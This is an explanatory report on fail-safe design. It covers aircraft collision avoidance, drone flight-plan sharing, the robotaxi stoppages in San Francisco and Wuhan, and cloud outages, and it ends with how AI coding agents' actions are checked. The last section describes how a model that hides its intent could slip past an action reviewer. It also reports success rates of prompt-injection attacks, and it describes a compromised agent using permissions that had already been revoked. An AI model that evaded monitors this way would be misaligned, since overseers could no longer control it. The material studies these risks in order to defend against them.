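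Position data was also missing. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their own position, usually from satellite navigation, and aircraft with ADS-B In can receive these broadcasts and show them to the crew. Niles reports in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that the jet had no ADS-B In and the helicopter's ADS-B Out was not working, so adding a receiver to the jet would not by itself have supplied the missing broadcast. The safety board's leading recommendation was to use ADS-B In alongside ADS-B Out, according to FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*.

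Newer collision avoidance software might have helped despite the low altitude. Niles reports that the jet's crew had about one second to react and would have had about eight with a more advanced system, which he identifies as ACAS Xr, although the safety board describes Xr as the helicopter version. In its simulations, the board equipped the helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr and left the jet's altitude limits unchanged. This cut the risk of a near collision by more than half, but a substantial part of the risk remained.

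### Drones that share their flight plans

Small drones usually fly below airliners and in numbers too large for controllers to direct by voice. Many operators therefore rely on service providers, companies that plan flights and check them against each other. Two drones in the same area may use different providers, so the providers need a way to find each other's flights.

A 2021 standard from the standards body ASTM solves this with a *discovery service*. It works like an index. It records which provider has a flight planned in which area and at what time, but the provider keeps the details. Suppose a delivery company wants to cross a park between 10:00 and 10:05:

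1. Its provider asks the discovery service who else has plans for that area and time.
2. The service names the other providers concerned.
3. The company's provider gets the details directly from them and adjusts the route if there is a conflict.
4. It registers the new flight, and attaches the current version code of every plan it checked.
5. If another plan has appeared or changed in the meantime, the codes no longer match. The service refuses the registration, and the provider has to check again.

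The last step prevents two purchasing agents from each getting approval based on the same outdated total. The discovery service needs very little information to do this, because it only has to confirm that each provider has seen the latest plans.

If the discovery service is unavailable, providers cannot register new flights or routine changes. New flights cannot start, but drones already in the air can continue on routes the providers have checked. This is a reasonable compromise for deliveries, although a long outage would ground a whole region's fleet. Several organisations can run linked copies of the service to make an outage less likely. In InterUSS, an open-source version, a majority of the copies must agree on each change. If the network splits, any part without a majority stops accepting plans, so separate parts cannot approve conflicting flights.

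A drone that loses its control link needs a different fallback because nobody can send it a new route. Its operator programs a response in advance, such as continuing, circling, landing or returning home. Predictability matters more than which response the operator chooses. A drone that turns back at 10:04 may fly through airspace that another operator has reserved for 10:06. Under the ASTM standard, its provider marks the flight as a contingency and publishes the area where the drone could go, so that others can avoid it. Larger drones with transponders can also send the code 7400 to alert controllers that the link has failed. A mobile network outage could trigger many of these fallbacks at once, and a return route that is safe for one drone may be unsafe when fifty use it together.

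Aircraft that never registered a flight plan, such as a helicopter on a rescue flight or a hobbyist's drone, do not appear in the discovery service. Drones therefore also need a way to detect nearby aircraft, or an observer who can warn the pilot. Part 107, the standing US rule for small drones, requires them to give way to all other aircraft.

Since January 2023, EU regulations have let countries designate *U-space* airspace, where drones need a flight authorisation from a certified service provider. Providers handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. Crewed aircraft that enter without an air traffic control service must continuously make their position visible to the providers. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal included shared flight planning and, in some airspace, gave drones priority over crewed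 aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Under the proposal, a failed transmitter, like the one on the Washington helicopter, could change which aircraft is supposed to give way without either side knowing.

The approach has moved beyond staged trials. NASA and its partners tested it with drones over Reno and Corpus Christi in 2019. In July 2024 the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without observers on the ground, using shared flight plans to keep their drones apart. The authorisation shows that competing companies can coordinate without one central controller for all their flights, but not how often such a system would prevent a collision or how well it would work if the discovery service failed in heavy traffic.

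### What software agents can borrow

Aircraft collisions are an unusually simple danger to monitor, because a few measurements are enough to judge how close two aircraft are to colliding. The problem also nearly always involves just two aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski found no encounter in their data in which TCAS had to deal with several threats at once. The purchasing agents' shared limit, by contrast, involves the whole fleet.

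Aircraft also carry certified equipment that follows a common standard, and authorities assign their addresses. The tie-break between two TCAS units depends on both. If software agents could choose their own identifiers, each would have a reason to pick a low one to make the others yield. Agents from different companies would need a trusted registry before they could use the same method.

The priority rule transfers more easily, but an operator should not simply rank the local monitor above the centre. TCAS outranks the controller because it has better evidence about an imminent collision. For the purchasing agents, the centre has better evidence about the shared limit, and a local monitor has better evidence about its own agent's behaviour. Letting either block a payment would work well, because a refused payment is usually safe. That would not have settled the conflict at Überlingen, where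 TCAS and the controller were both ordering a manoeuvre and doing nothing was also dangerous. Operators of agents that cannot safely stop need to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority, and every agent has to follow the same rule.

TCAS on most aircraft can only advise, and crews followed it correctly about half the time. A software monitor that can hold an agent's payment has the advantage of not depending on the agent's cooperation. The centre should still receive an automatic record of each intervention. Otherwise it may, like the controller in Zurich, keep giving instructions that the local monitor has already overridden.

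## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

Robotaxis drive themselves but request help from a remote centre when their software is uncertain. In San Francisco in December 2025, the remote staff could not answer the cars' requests fast enough. In Wuhan in March 2026, at least 100 cars stopped on the same evening, and they may have lost contact with their centre altogether. In both cities, cars stood still in traffic lanes, and police or firefighters had to deal with them.

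### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo designed its San Francisco robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. This step fails closed, meaning that the car waits at the intersection until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice.

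On 20 December a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E led to a blackout across nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The city's answer, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), came two weeks later and drew on fire, police and emergency records. Together they give this sequence:

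| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. | city |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down. | Waymo |
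| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. | city |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders about that car. | city |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call the hotline about a car that is keeping a fire crew from a fire. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. | city |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends rides and steps up efforts to park its cars or recall them. | Waymo |
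| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports about stopped cars than at any other time that day. | city |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The overload therefore also delayed reports of its own effects, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. Earlier, in June 2025, the city had the same problem when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline, and Waymo dealt with it only after the mayor sent a text message.

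### What the counts include

Waymo had 829 cars in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. That is about two stops per car. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of cases, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

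The number of stops is a poor measure of how much the fleet obstructed traffic, because it could overstate or understate the obstruction. Waymo points out that the count includes cars caught in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and that a car that received help may not have needed it. But the count also treats a two-hour stop the same as a two-minute one. A car that waited 50 minutes for an answer and then drove off would be among the 96%. The length and location of each stop would resolve much of this uncertainty, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed records. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to say how long the obstructions lasted.

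The cars handled most of the dark traffic signals. Three days after the blackout, Waymo reported in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, that would be fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted multiple calls about the same incident as one and excluded complaints without a specific location. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, once for 41 minutes. People call more often during a blackout, but emergency calls of all kinds rose by only about 40% that day, far less than reports about driverless cars.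 The city considers its figures much too low because its staff put emergency work before record-keeping.

Waymo's account and the city's differ on some points. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four. Waymo says requests surged at about 5 p.m., but firefighters had moved a car more than two hours earlier. Both times may be right, since Waymo was describing trouble at dark signals and the firefighters had a car in their way.

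The reports also peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides keeps new passengers out of the cars, but a car waiting at an intersection for a response still can't return to its depot until it gets one.

### How the backlog grows

Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests, which can build up quickly. Let *a* be the number of requests that arrive each minute and *s* the number that the staff can answer. If *a* is larger than *s*, the backlog grows by *a* − *s* requests every minute, and a new request waits about (backlog ÷ *s*) minutes.

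The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. Ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening 10 requests arrive each minute, and half the staff's time is free. In a blackout 25 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 5 a minute:

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
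| 8 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 15 minutes |

From the eighth minute on, every new request leads to a stop of at least two minutes, which is long enough to be included in the official count. If the surge ends after an hour and requests fall back to 10 a minute, the staff need another half-hour to clear the 300 waiting cars.

Three more assistants or 20% fewer requests would have prevented this backlog. But the operator would have had no warning on a normal evening, because it then seemed to have more than enough staff.

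In a real fleet, a car that is already waiting sends no new requests about the same light, so the backlog cannot grow much beyond the number of cars. But waiting cars block the road for others, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that pictures from that night showed some robotaxis blocking others. If three stand in a line and the staff answer the last one first, none can move. Smith only speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone, but SFCTA reports that Waymo has since set up a form of triage.

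Outsiders cannot work out how close an operator is to being overloaded. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven US companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to disclose it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). Waymo did disclose that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. Estimating how large a surge those assistants could handle would also require the rate of requests and the time each one takes.

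### Waymo's repairs

Waymo added the confirmation step as a precaution during its early deployment. The step worked in smaller outages, but Waymo acknowledged needing to adapt it to the fleet's current size.

Waymo made two main changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so managers can react sooner. In the example above, an alert within the first five minutes would have come when only about 25 cars were waiting. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there enough context to cross more dark intersections without sending a request. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo director told the March hearing that the company could now send this information to the whole fleet.

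The blackout flag looks like the more valuable repair because one broadcast can replace hundreds of separate requests, but it has to reach the cars. On 20 December most of the stopped cars eventually drove on, which suggests that the link was working and the answers were late. If a blackout also took down the mobile network, a possibility that Smith raised, the cars could neither receive the flag nor ask for help. They would then need a rule of their own, such as treating several dark signals in a row as a blackout.

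Letting cars proceed without confirmation may also make them less safe, if remote assistants sometimes catch a car's mistakes. But assistants can introduce mistakes too. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

The flag does not help cars that get stuck for other reasons. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). On 18 November, the company paused its service there after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

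Five days later, Waymo suspended its whole San Francisco service at 4 a.m. because of approaching storms, Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Withdrawing early lets the cars return while the roads are still clear, but it leaves the city without the service for as long as the threat lasts. It also works only for dangers that someone can forecast, and the substation fire could not have been forecast.

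### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, began to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

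*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. The app kept showing the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about 30 minutes, an automated message attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic, and the trip, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. It could evidently still drive by then, so a mechanical breakdown seems unlikely.

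The only official explanation is the suspected "system failure" that police reported within hours. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, they had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese news site, states this as fact. It adds, without giving a source, that the lost link triggered a "minimal risk strategy" under which the cars stopped where they were.

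Later reports have not confirmed this. On 24 July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) noted that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs. A lost link fits what the company told passengers, but a crashed central server or a faulty command sent to every car could have looked much the same from inside a car. Each of these faults would need a different repair.

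### How regulators responded

China's response affected the whole industry. On 14 April, three ministries called for nationwide self-inspections, the People's Government of Hunan Province reported in *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). Later that month, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the authorities had stopped issuing new permits (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*). Companies could not add cars, start pilot projects or enter new cities, even if their fleets had run normally. Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended.

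The review ended in late June, and The Star reported in July that permits were gradually resuming. By August, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in some outer districts of Wuhan, according to FintecDaily. That month Baidu also added network failures and power cuts to the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride, though drivers stuck behind a stopped car haven't agreed to those terms.

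China has also written its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which the industry ministry announced on 4 August and which takes effect the following July. According to 凤凰网, the draft completed in June required a car to handle the situation with its own systems if communication became unreliable or remote assistance failed. This clause bears most directly on Wuhan, because it would allow a car to use remote help but not to depend on it. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies must set up risk management and test their systems in simulation, on closed courses and on real roads before deployment.

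San Francisco asked California regulators to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans, test them in exercises with city agencies and share data on stops, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Waymo had told the regulators that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that they needed to address in their rule-making.

In August 2026, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state. The commission's staff had first asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions, and they accepted its answer. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, as they had in San Francisco. The staff did not decide whether this could happen, ruling the objection outside the scope of the approval because another agency oversees road safety and wider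 policy belongs in the rule-making.

### When a whole fleet stops at once

Stopping is a sensible fallback when one car's software can't handle a situation, because other drivers can usually get round the car and an ambulance can take another street. This no longer holds when many cars stop for the same reason.

Suppose an ambulance has three routes, and a stopped robotaxi has a 1% chance of blocking each one. If the cars stop independently, they block all three routes one time in a million. If a blackout raises the chance to 30% for each route, they block all three 2.7% of the time, even if the blockages are otherwise independent. Tests of a single car would not reveal this danger, and neither would years of service in which cars stopped one at a time.

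A limit on how many cars may be stopped at once in a district's traffic lanes applies to the whole fleet, so no car can check it alone. The centre could count the stopped cars and direct them, but in San Francisco it was overloaded, and in Wuhan the cars may not have been able to reach it.

Designers can replace the limit with a local rule that each car must clear the lane by itself. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a safe fallback state needs a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not arguably shouldn't count as fully capable of driving without human help. Zhu also said the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars often do this when the cars cannot reach remote staff in time, but the office points out that a car may need guidance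 to pull over.

Like any backup controller, the rule works only if the car starts following it while it can still reach safety. Before a car arrives at an intersection where the traffic lights are out, it could ask for confirmation and, if no answer comes within a set time, pull over while there is still a free space at the kerb. But fifty cars on the same street may not all find a space, and a robotaxi that waits too long can run out of battery. San Francisco's proposed exercises could expose these problems if they assume that the whole fleet needs the fallback at once.

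## Cloud outages caused by central control services

Cloud providers check practically every request that reaches them, whereas a robotaxi requests confirmation from its remote centre only occasionally. Many of the requests to cloud providers come from other programs, so the checks resemble those that a large fleet of software agents would need. At Google, a system called Service Control does much of this checking. According to Google's *Service Control API*, it determines whether an operation may proceed, allocates quota (how much of a service a customer may use) and records the results. It is therefore a runtime monitor that can hold actions before they take effect.

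Cloud providers also publish accounts of their failures. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, commits to publishing a summary of every failure with broad and significant effects on customers. The companies write these accounts themselves, and outsiders can't check most of the details. But the accounts give precise timings and describe design mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

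Google's full report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a feature that engineers had added to Service Control two weeks earlier. They released it one region at a time to catch faults early, but the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields to the data that Service Control reads. Google copies such data to all regions within seconds, so Service Control tried to read the blank fields in every region, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google's systems rejected customers' requests worldwide, but rented servers that were already running kept working, according to Google (2025).

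Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had turned off the faulty check everywhere, using an off switch built in as a precaution. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, the restarting copies of Service Control all read the same database at once and overloaded it. The slowest region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because engineers had to limit how many copies could start at a time.

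Each region had its own copy of Service Control and its own database. This separation would have contained a fire or a power cut, but every copy ran the same code and received the same policy data, so they all failed together. Google now plans to roll out such data gradually and check for problems as it spreads. If safety rules for agents were rolled out the same way, an urgent ban would take longer to reach every agent.

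The outage also disabled some of the tools used to detect it. Google's status page was down for about the first hour, and some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud.

### Whether to let requests through when a check fails

Google decided to redesign Service Control so that it fails open if one of its checks breaks. This makes sense for quotas because most customers would stay within their quota anyway, and a few hours of overuse would only take up some of Google's capacity.

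Choosing whether to fail open or closed is harder for a safety check than for a quota check. Suppose a service receives a million requests an hour, one in 100,000 of them is harmful, and its safety check is down for three hours. If the service fails open, 30 harmful requests get through. If it fails closed, it blocks nearly three million legitimate ones. Thirty agents deleting company databases would matter far more than 30 customers exceeding their quotas. If an attacker had crashed the check, harmful requests would also be more common than one in 100,000.

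The internet company Cloudflare had chosen to make several of its security products fail closed. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes how an outage at an outside cloud provider that day took down a central data store, which held access policies and users' identity information. For almost two and a half hours, Cloudflare's login service refused every login that depended on a user's identity. Its traffic filter also blocked connections so that nobody could bypass customers' rules.

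Cloudflare engineers turned off one step of the test that distinguishes people from bots so that human visitors would not be locked out. Bots still could not pass the test, but a visitor who had passed it once could reuse the same proof several times. An operator can therefore sometimes turn off part of a check and keep the rest.

Cloudflare's customers also had an emergency override for disconnecting their devices from its service, but it depended on the same data store, so it stopped working when they might have needed it. An emergency stop for AI agents would be just as unreliable if it shared a login system or database with the monitor it was meant to back up.

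Google (2026) reports that a faulty configuration change in February 2026 reduced the capacity of a safety filtering service that supports all its Gemini models. For nearly two hours, errors increased for customers who used the models through Google's cloud and for products built on the models, including Google's own support agent. The filter apparently failed closed, at least for the requests that returned errors. A fault in one shared monitor can therefore interrupt many agents that are otherwise working normally.

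### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes an outage that lasted more than 14 hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in less than three.

The fault was in the records that translate the name of DynamoDB, a widely used AWS database, into network addresses. One program wrote plans for these records, and three independent copies of a second program applied them. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in force. Shortly before midnight, this went wrong:

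1. The first copy checked its plan and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy applied its old plan over the new one, because its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second copy deleted this old plan, which was now in force. DynamoDB's main name no longer had any addresses.

The programs could not repair this themselves, so staff had to fix it by hand. AWS used several copies to keep the system running if one failed, but this fault could happen only because more than one was running. The drone discovery service avoids the problem by checking version codes at the moment it registers a flight.

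The missing addresses also affected the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a lease on each server and renews the lease by checking in with the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases across the region began to expire. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease.

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and the manager began to re-establish the leases. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before the manager could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it.

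A manager can work at full speed and still grant no new leases. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 servers need leases, the manager can process 100 attempts a minute, and an attempt expires after five minutes. The first 500 succeed. Every later attempt has expired by the time the manager processes it, and the server goes to the back of the queue, so the remaining 9,500 servers never get a lease. If the manager instead admitted 400 servers at a time, it would finish each batch in four minutes, before any attempt expired, and all 10,000 servers in 100 minutes.

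At 4:14 a.m. AWS engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected manager machines, which emptied their queues. All servers had leases again by 5:28. The system that sends network settings to new virtual machines then became backlogged and did not catch up until 10:36.

AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid answers, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate users. A fallback that starts only when a monitor stops responding does not protect against a monitor that returns wrong verdicts.

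### Health checks that removed working machines

AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, rely on a monitor that takes unhealthy machines out of service. During the recovery, some new servers failed its checks only because their network settings had not arrived. Machines went out of service, passed the next check, returned and failed again. This cycle overloaded the monitor, which then triggered the removal of more capacity. Engineers ended the connection errors by turning off automatic removal.

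Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records a similar failure on 29 September 2026. Traffic to a service in Sweden rose to about 20 times its normal level, and copies of the service could no longer open connections to their database. Their health check required such a connection, so an automatic system kept restarting them, which left fewer copies to handle the traffic. The database was healthy, and adding computing power did not help. The failures lasted almost six hours and affected Azure OpenAI and Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. Service began to recover once engineers changed the health check to no longer depend on a remote connection.

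In both cases, a monitor treated a missing connection or setting as a fault in the machine. A fleet monitor that shuts down every agent it can't verify could do the same. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. An operator of AI agents could similarly require human approval before a monitor stops more than, say, 5% of the fleet. But if an attacker had taken over 20% of the agents, that limit would delay the shutdown of most of them.

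### Staggered reconnection

Google's report attributes part of the slow recovery to the lack of *randomised exponential backoff*. With this method, a machine that fails to connect waits a random time before trying again. The range of possible waits doubles after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight.

Suppose 1,000 agents lose contact with a central service that can reconnect 100 of them per second. If they all try in the first second after it returns, the load is ten times its capacity. If each picks a random moment in the first 20 seconds, about 50 try per second. The average agent then waits 10 seconds, either idle or working without supervision. An operator could reduce this risk by reserving the first few seconds for reconnecting the agents that can do the most damage.

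Random delays may not be enough if agents have also built up a backlog of work. An earlier entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a February outage that began with a safety measure. An automatic job meant to close unnecessary public access to stored files also blocked access to files that virtual machines need to start. When engineers restored access, the blocked work resumed all at once and overloaded a service that gives programs their digital identities.

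Failed requests triggered automatic retries, which added to the load. The system redirected retries from the eastern US to the western US and overloaded the service there too. Engineers twice increased the western service's capacity without success. They then removed all traffic, let the machines recover, and brought the traffic back gradually. This second overload lasted about six hours, nearly as long as the original problem. A backup centre may therefore fail soon after the first if it receives all the first one's retries.

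### Last known good rules

After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare changed how its systems respond to settings they cannot use. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes keeping the last known good settings where possible, which the company calls "fail stale". A system fails open or closed only when no such settings exist, and Cloudflare has chosen between the two case by case.

This approach could have prevented Google's crash in June 2025 if Service Control had rejected the policy with blank fields and kept the old one. But it works only for recognisably broken rules. If someone changed the purchasing agents' shared limit from 1,000 to 10,000 by mistake, the new rule would look valid.

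Stored rules also help when a system cannot fetch new ones. On 30 September 2026, some gateways that connect companies' own networks to Microsoft's cloud restarted and could not fetch their settings. Microsoft reports that after about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last good settings from local storage and reconnected. A shorter wait would have restored service sooner, but gateways would also have used old settings during minor delays.

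Deciding how often machines should refresh their rules involves a similar compromise. In June 2026, a surge in traffic overloaded the database that holds information about Gemini's available tools, and about half of users' prompts failed. Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026) explains that servers had kept this information for only one minute before fetching it again. Google raised this to 20 minutes. For 1,000 servers that each fetch one record, the change would cut the load from 1,000 fetches a minute to 50. But a server might then keep offering a tool for up to 20 minutes after someone withdrew it.

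### Network switches without a controller

Some networks have a central controller that gives switches rules for forwarding traffic. A switch can ask the controller about traffic that its rules do not cover. The Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.3.2* (2013) defines two modes for a switch that has lost contact with all its controllers:

| Mode | What the switch does | Main cost |
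|---|---|---|
| Fail secure | follows its existing rules until they expire, and drops traffic that it would have sent to the controller | new kinds of legitimate traffic stop |
| Fail standalone | forwards traffic as an ordinary switch would | traffic that the controller would have blocked can get through |

Tintel, a software developer, warns that standalone mode in Open vSwitch, a widely used software switch, might be a security hazard because it allows all traffic. He says secure mode drops all traffic, which is probably what happens when a switch has no rules yet, for instance just after a restart.

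Secure mode can also be more reliable when a switch has rules. In *Set secure fail mode for physical bridges*, Mlnarik (2016) chose it for the cloud software OpenStack because it left a switch's rules in place when the controller was overloaded or unreachable. The default setting erased them, which could disrupt the network.

A switch also takes time to detect that it has lost its connection to the controller. A Juniper switch treats the connection as lost after 120 seconds without a message, then tries to restore it for 10 seconds before changing mode.

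The purchasing agents could have a version of secure mode. After losing contact with the centre, they would continue with repeat orders that the centre had already approved and refuse anything new. To keep spending within the shared limit of 1,000, the centre would have to set aside money for those repeat orders in advance.

### Permissions revoked during an outage

The last known good rules may include a permission that someone has since withdrawn. Suppose a supplier's ordering system loses contact with the company's centre at 13:55. At 14:00 the company discovers that an attacker controls agent D and revokes D's permission to buy. The supplier's system still has the list of permissions from 13:55, so it accepts D's orders until it reconnects. Every component is working as designed, and the centre's records show that D has no access.

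Two Cloudflare outages in 2025 created conditions in which a newly hired employee could be locked out while one who had just been dismissed still had access. In June, some users with valid sessions could continue working while updates to user identities failed, according to Hartman and Desai. In November, most new logins failed but existing sessions continued (Cloudflare, 2025). Neither account mentions anyone using a revoked permission.

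A lease limits the damage. If the supplier's system accepts permissions for only 10 minutes after its last contact with the centre, D's orders stop at 14:05. But A, B and C also can't order from that supplier after 14:05, although they have done nothing wrong. The operator could set a longer limit for small orders of essential goods than for large or unusual ones. Prohibitions don't need to expire. If the list from 13:55 already barred D, the supplier's system should keep refusing its orders however long the outage lasts.

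## How deployed AI agents are monitored and what incidents and surveys show

Companies that sell AI agents now have to decide what an agent does when its checks break, just as cloud providers do for their services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run software on a user's computer. In both, a second AI model can check the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Companies that build agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can have an outside service check each action.

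### What the monitors check before an agent acts

Codex works inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. By default, it can change files only in the current project and cannot use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that handles Codex's requests to cross that boundary. The reviewer reads a shortened record of the session and the exact request, then approves or denies it. It does not receive Codex's hidden reasoning or review actions inside the sandbox.

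*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex in use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At these ratios, 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day would make 72,000 requests a day to leave the sandbox. People would have to answer all of them under manual approval, but only about 300 with the reviewer.

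Trębacz and colleagues warn that this arrangement does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's "auto mode" handles actions in a fixed order. It first applies rules written by the user or an administrator. It then allows most reading and most edits to files in the project, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a model that checks the action. In requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly.

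If the agent hands part of its task to a subagent, the classifier checks the assignment, then the subagent's actions, and finally its work and report. It also checks messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

In both products, each check covers a single session, so it works like a local monitor even when it runs on the developer's servers. If the four purchasing agents ran as separate sessions, their company would have to add its own monitor to enforce the shared limit.

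### How the checks compare with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company stopped relying on users to approve each action. Users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that many click without reading. To test this, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared their decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands:

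| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so fatigue probably explains part of their low rate. But they were working in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files.

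Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist instructions that attackers hide in web pages and other material. Each agent faced 720 attempts. Against Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with its reviewer on, compared with 19.03% when it had full access and no reviewer. No attempt succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without any checks, so the models' own resistance mostly explains that result. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

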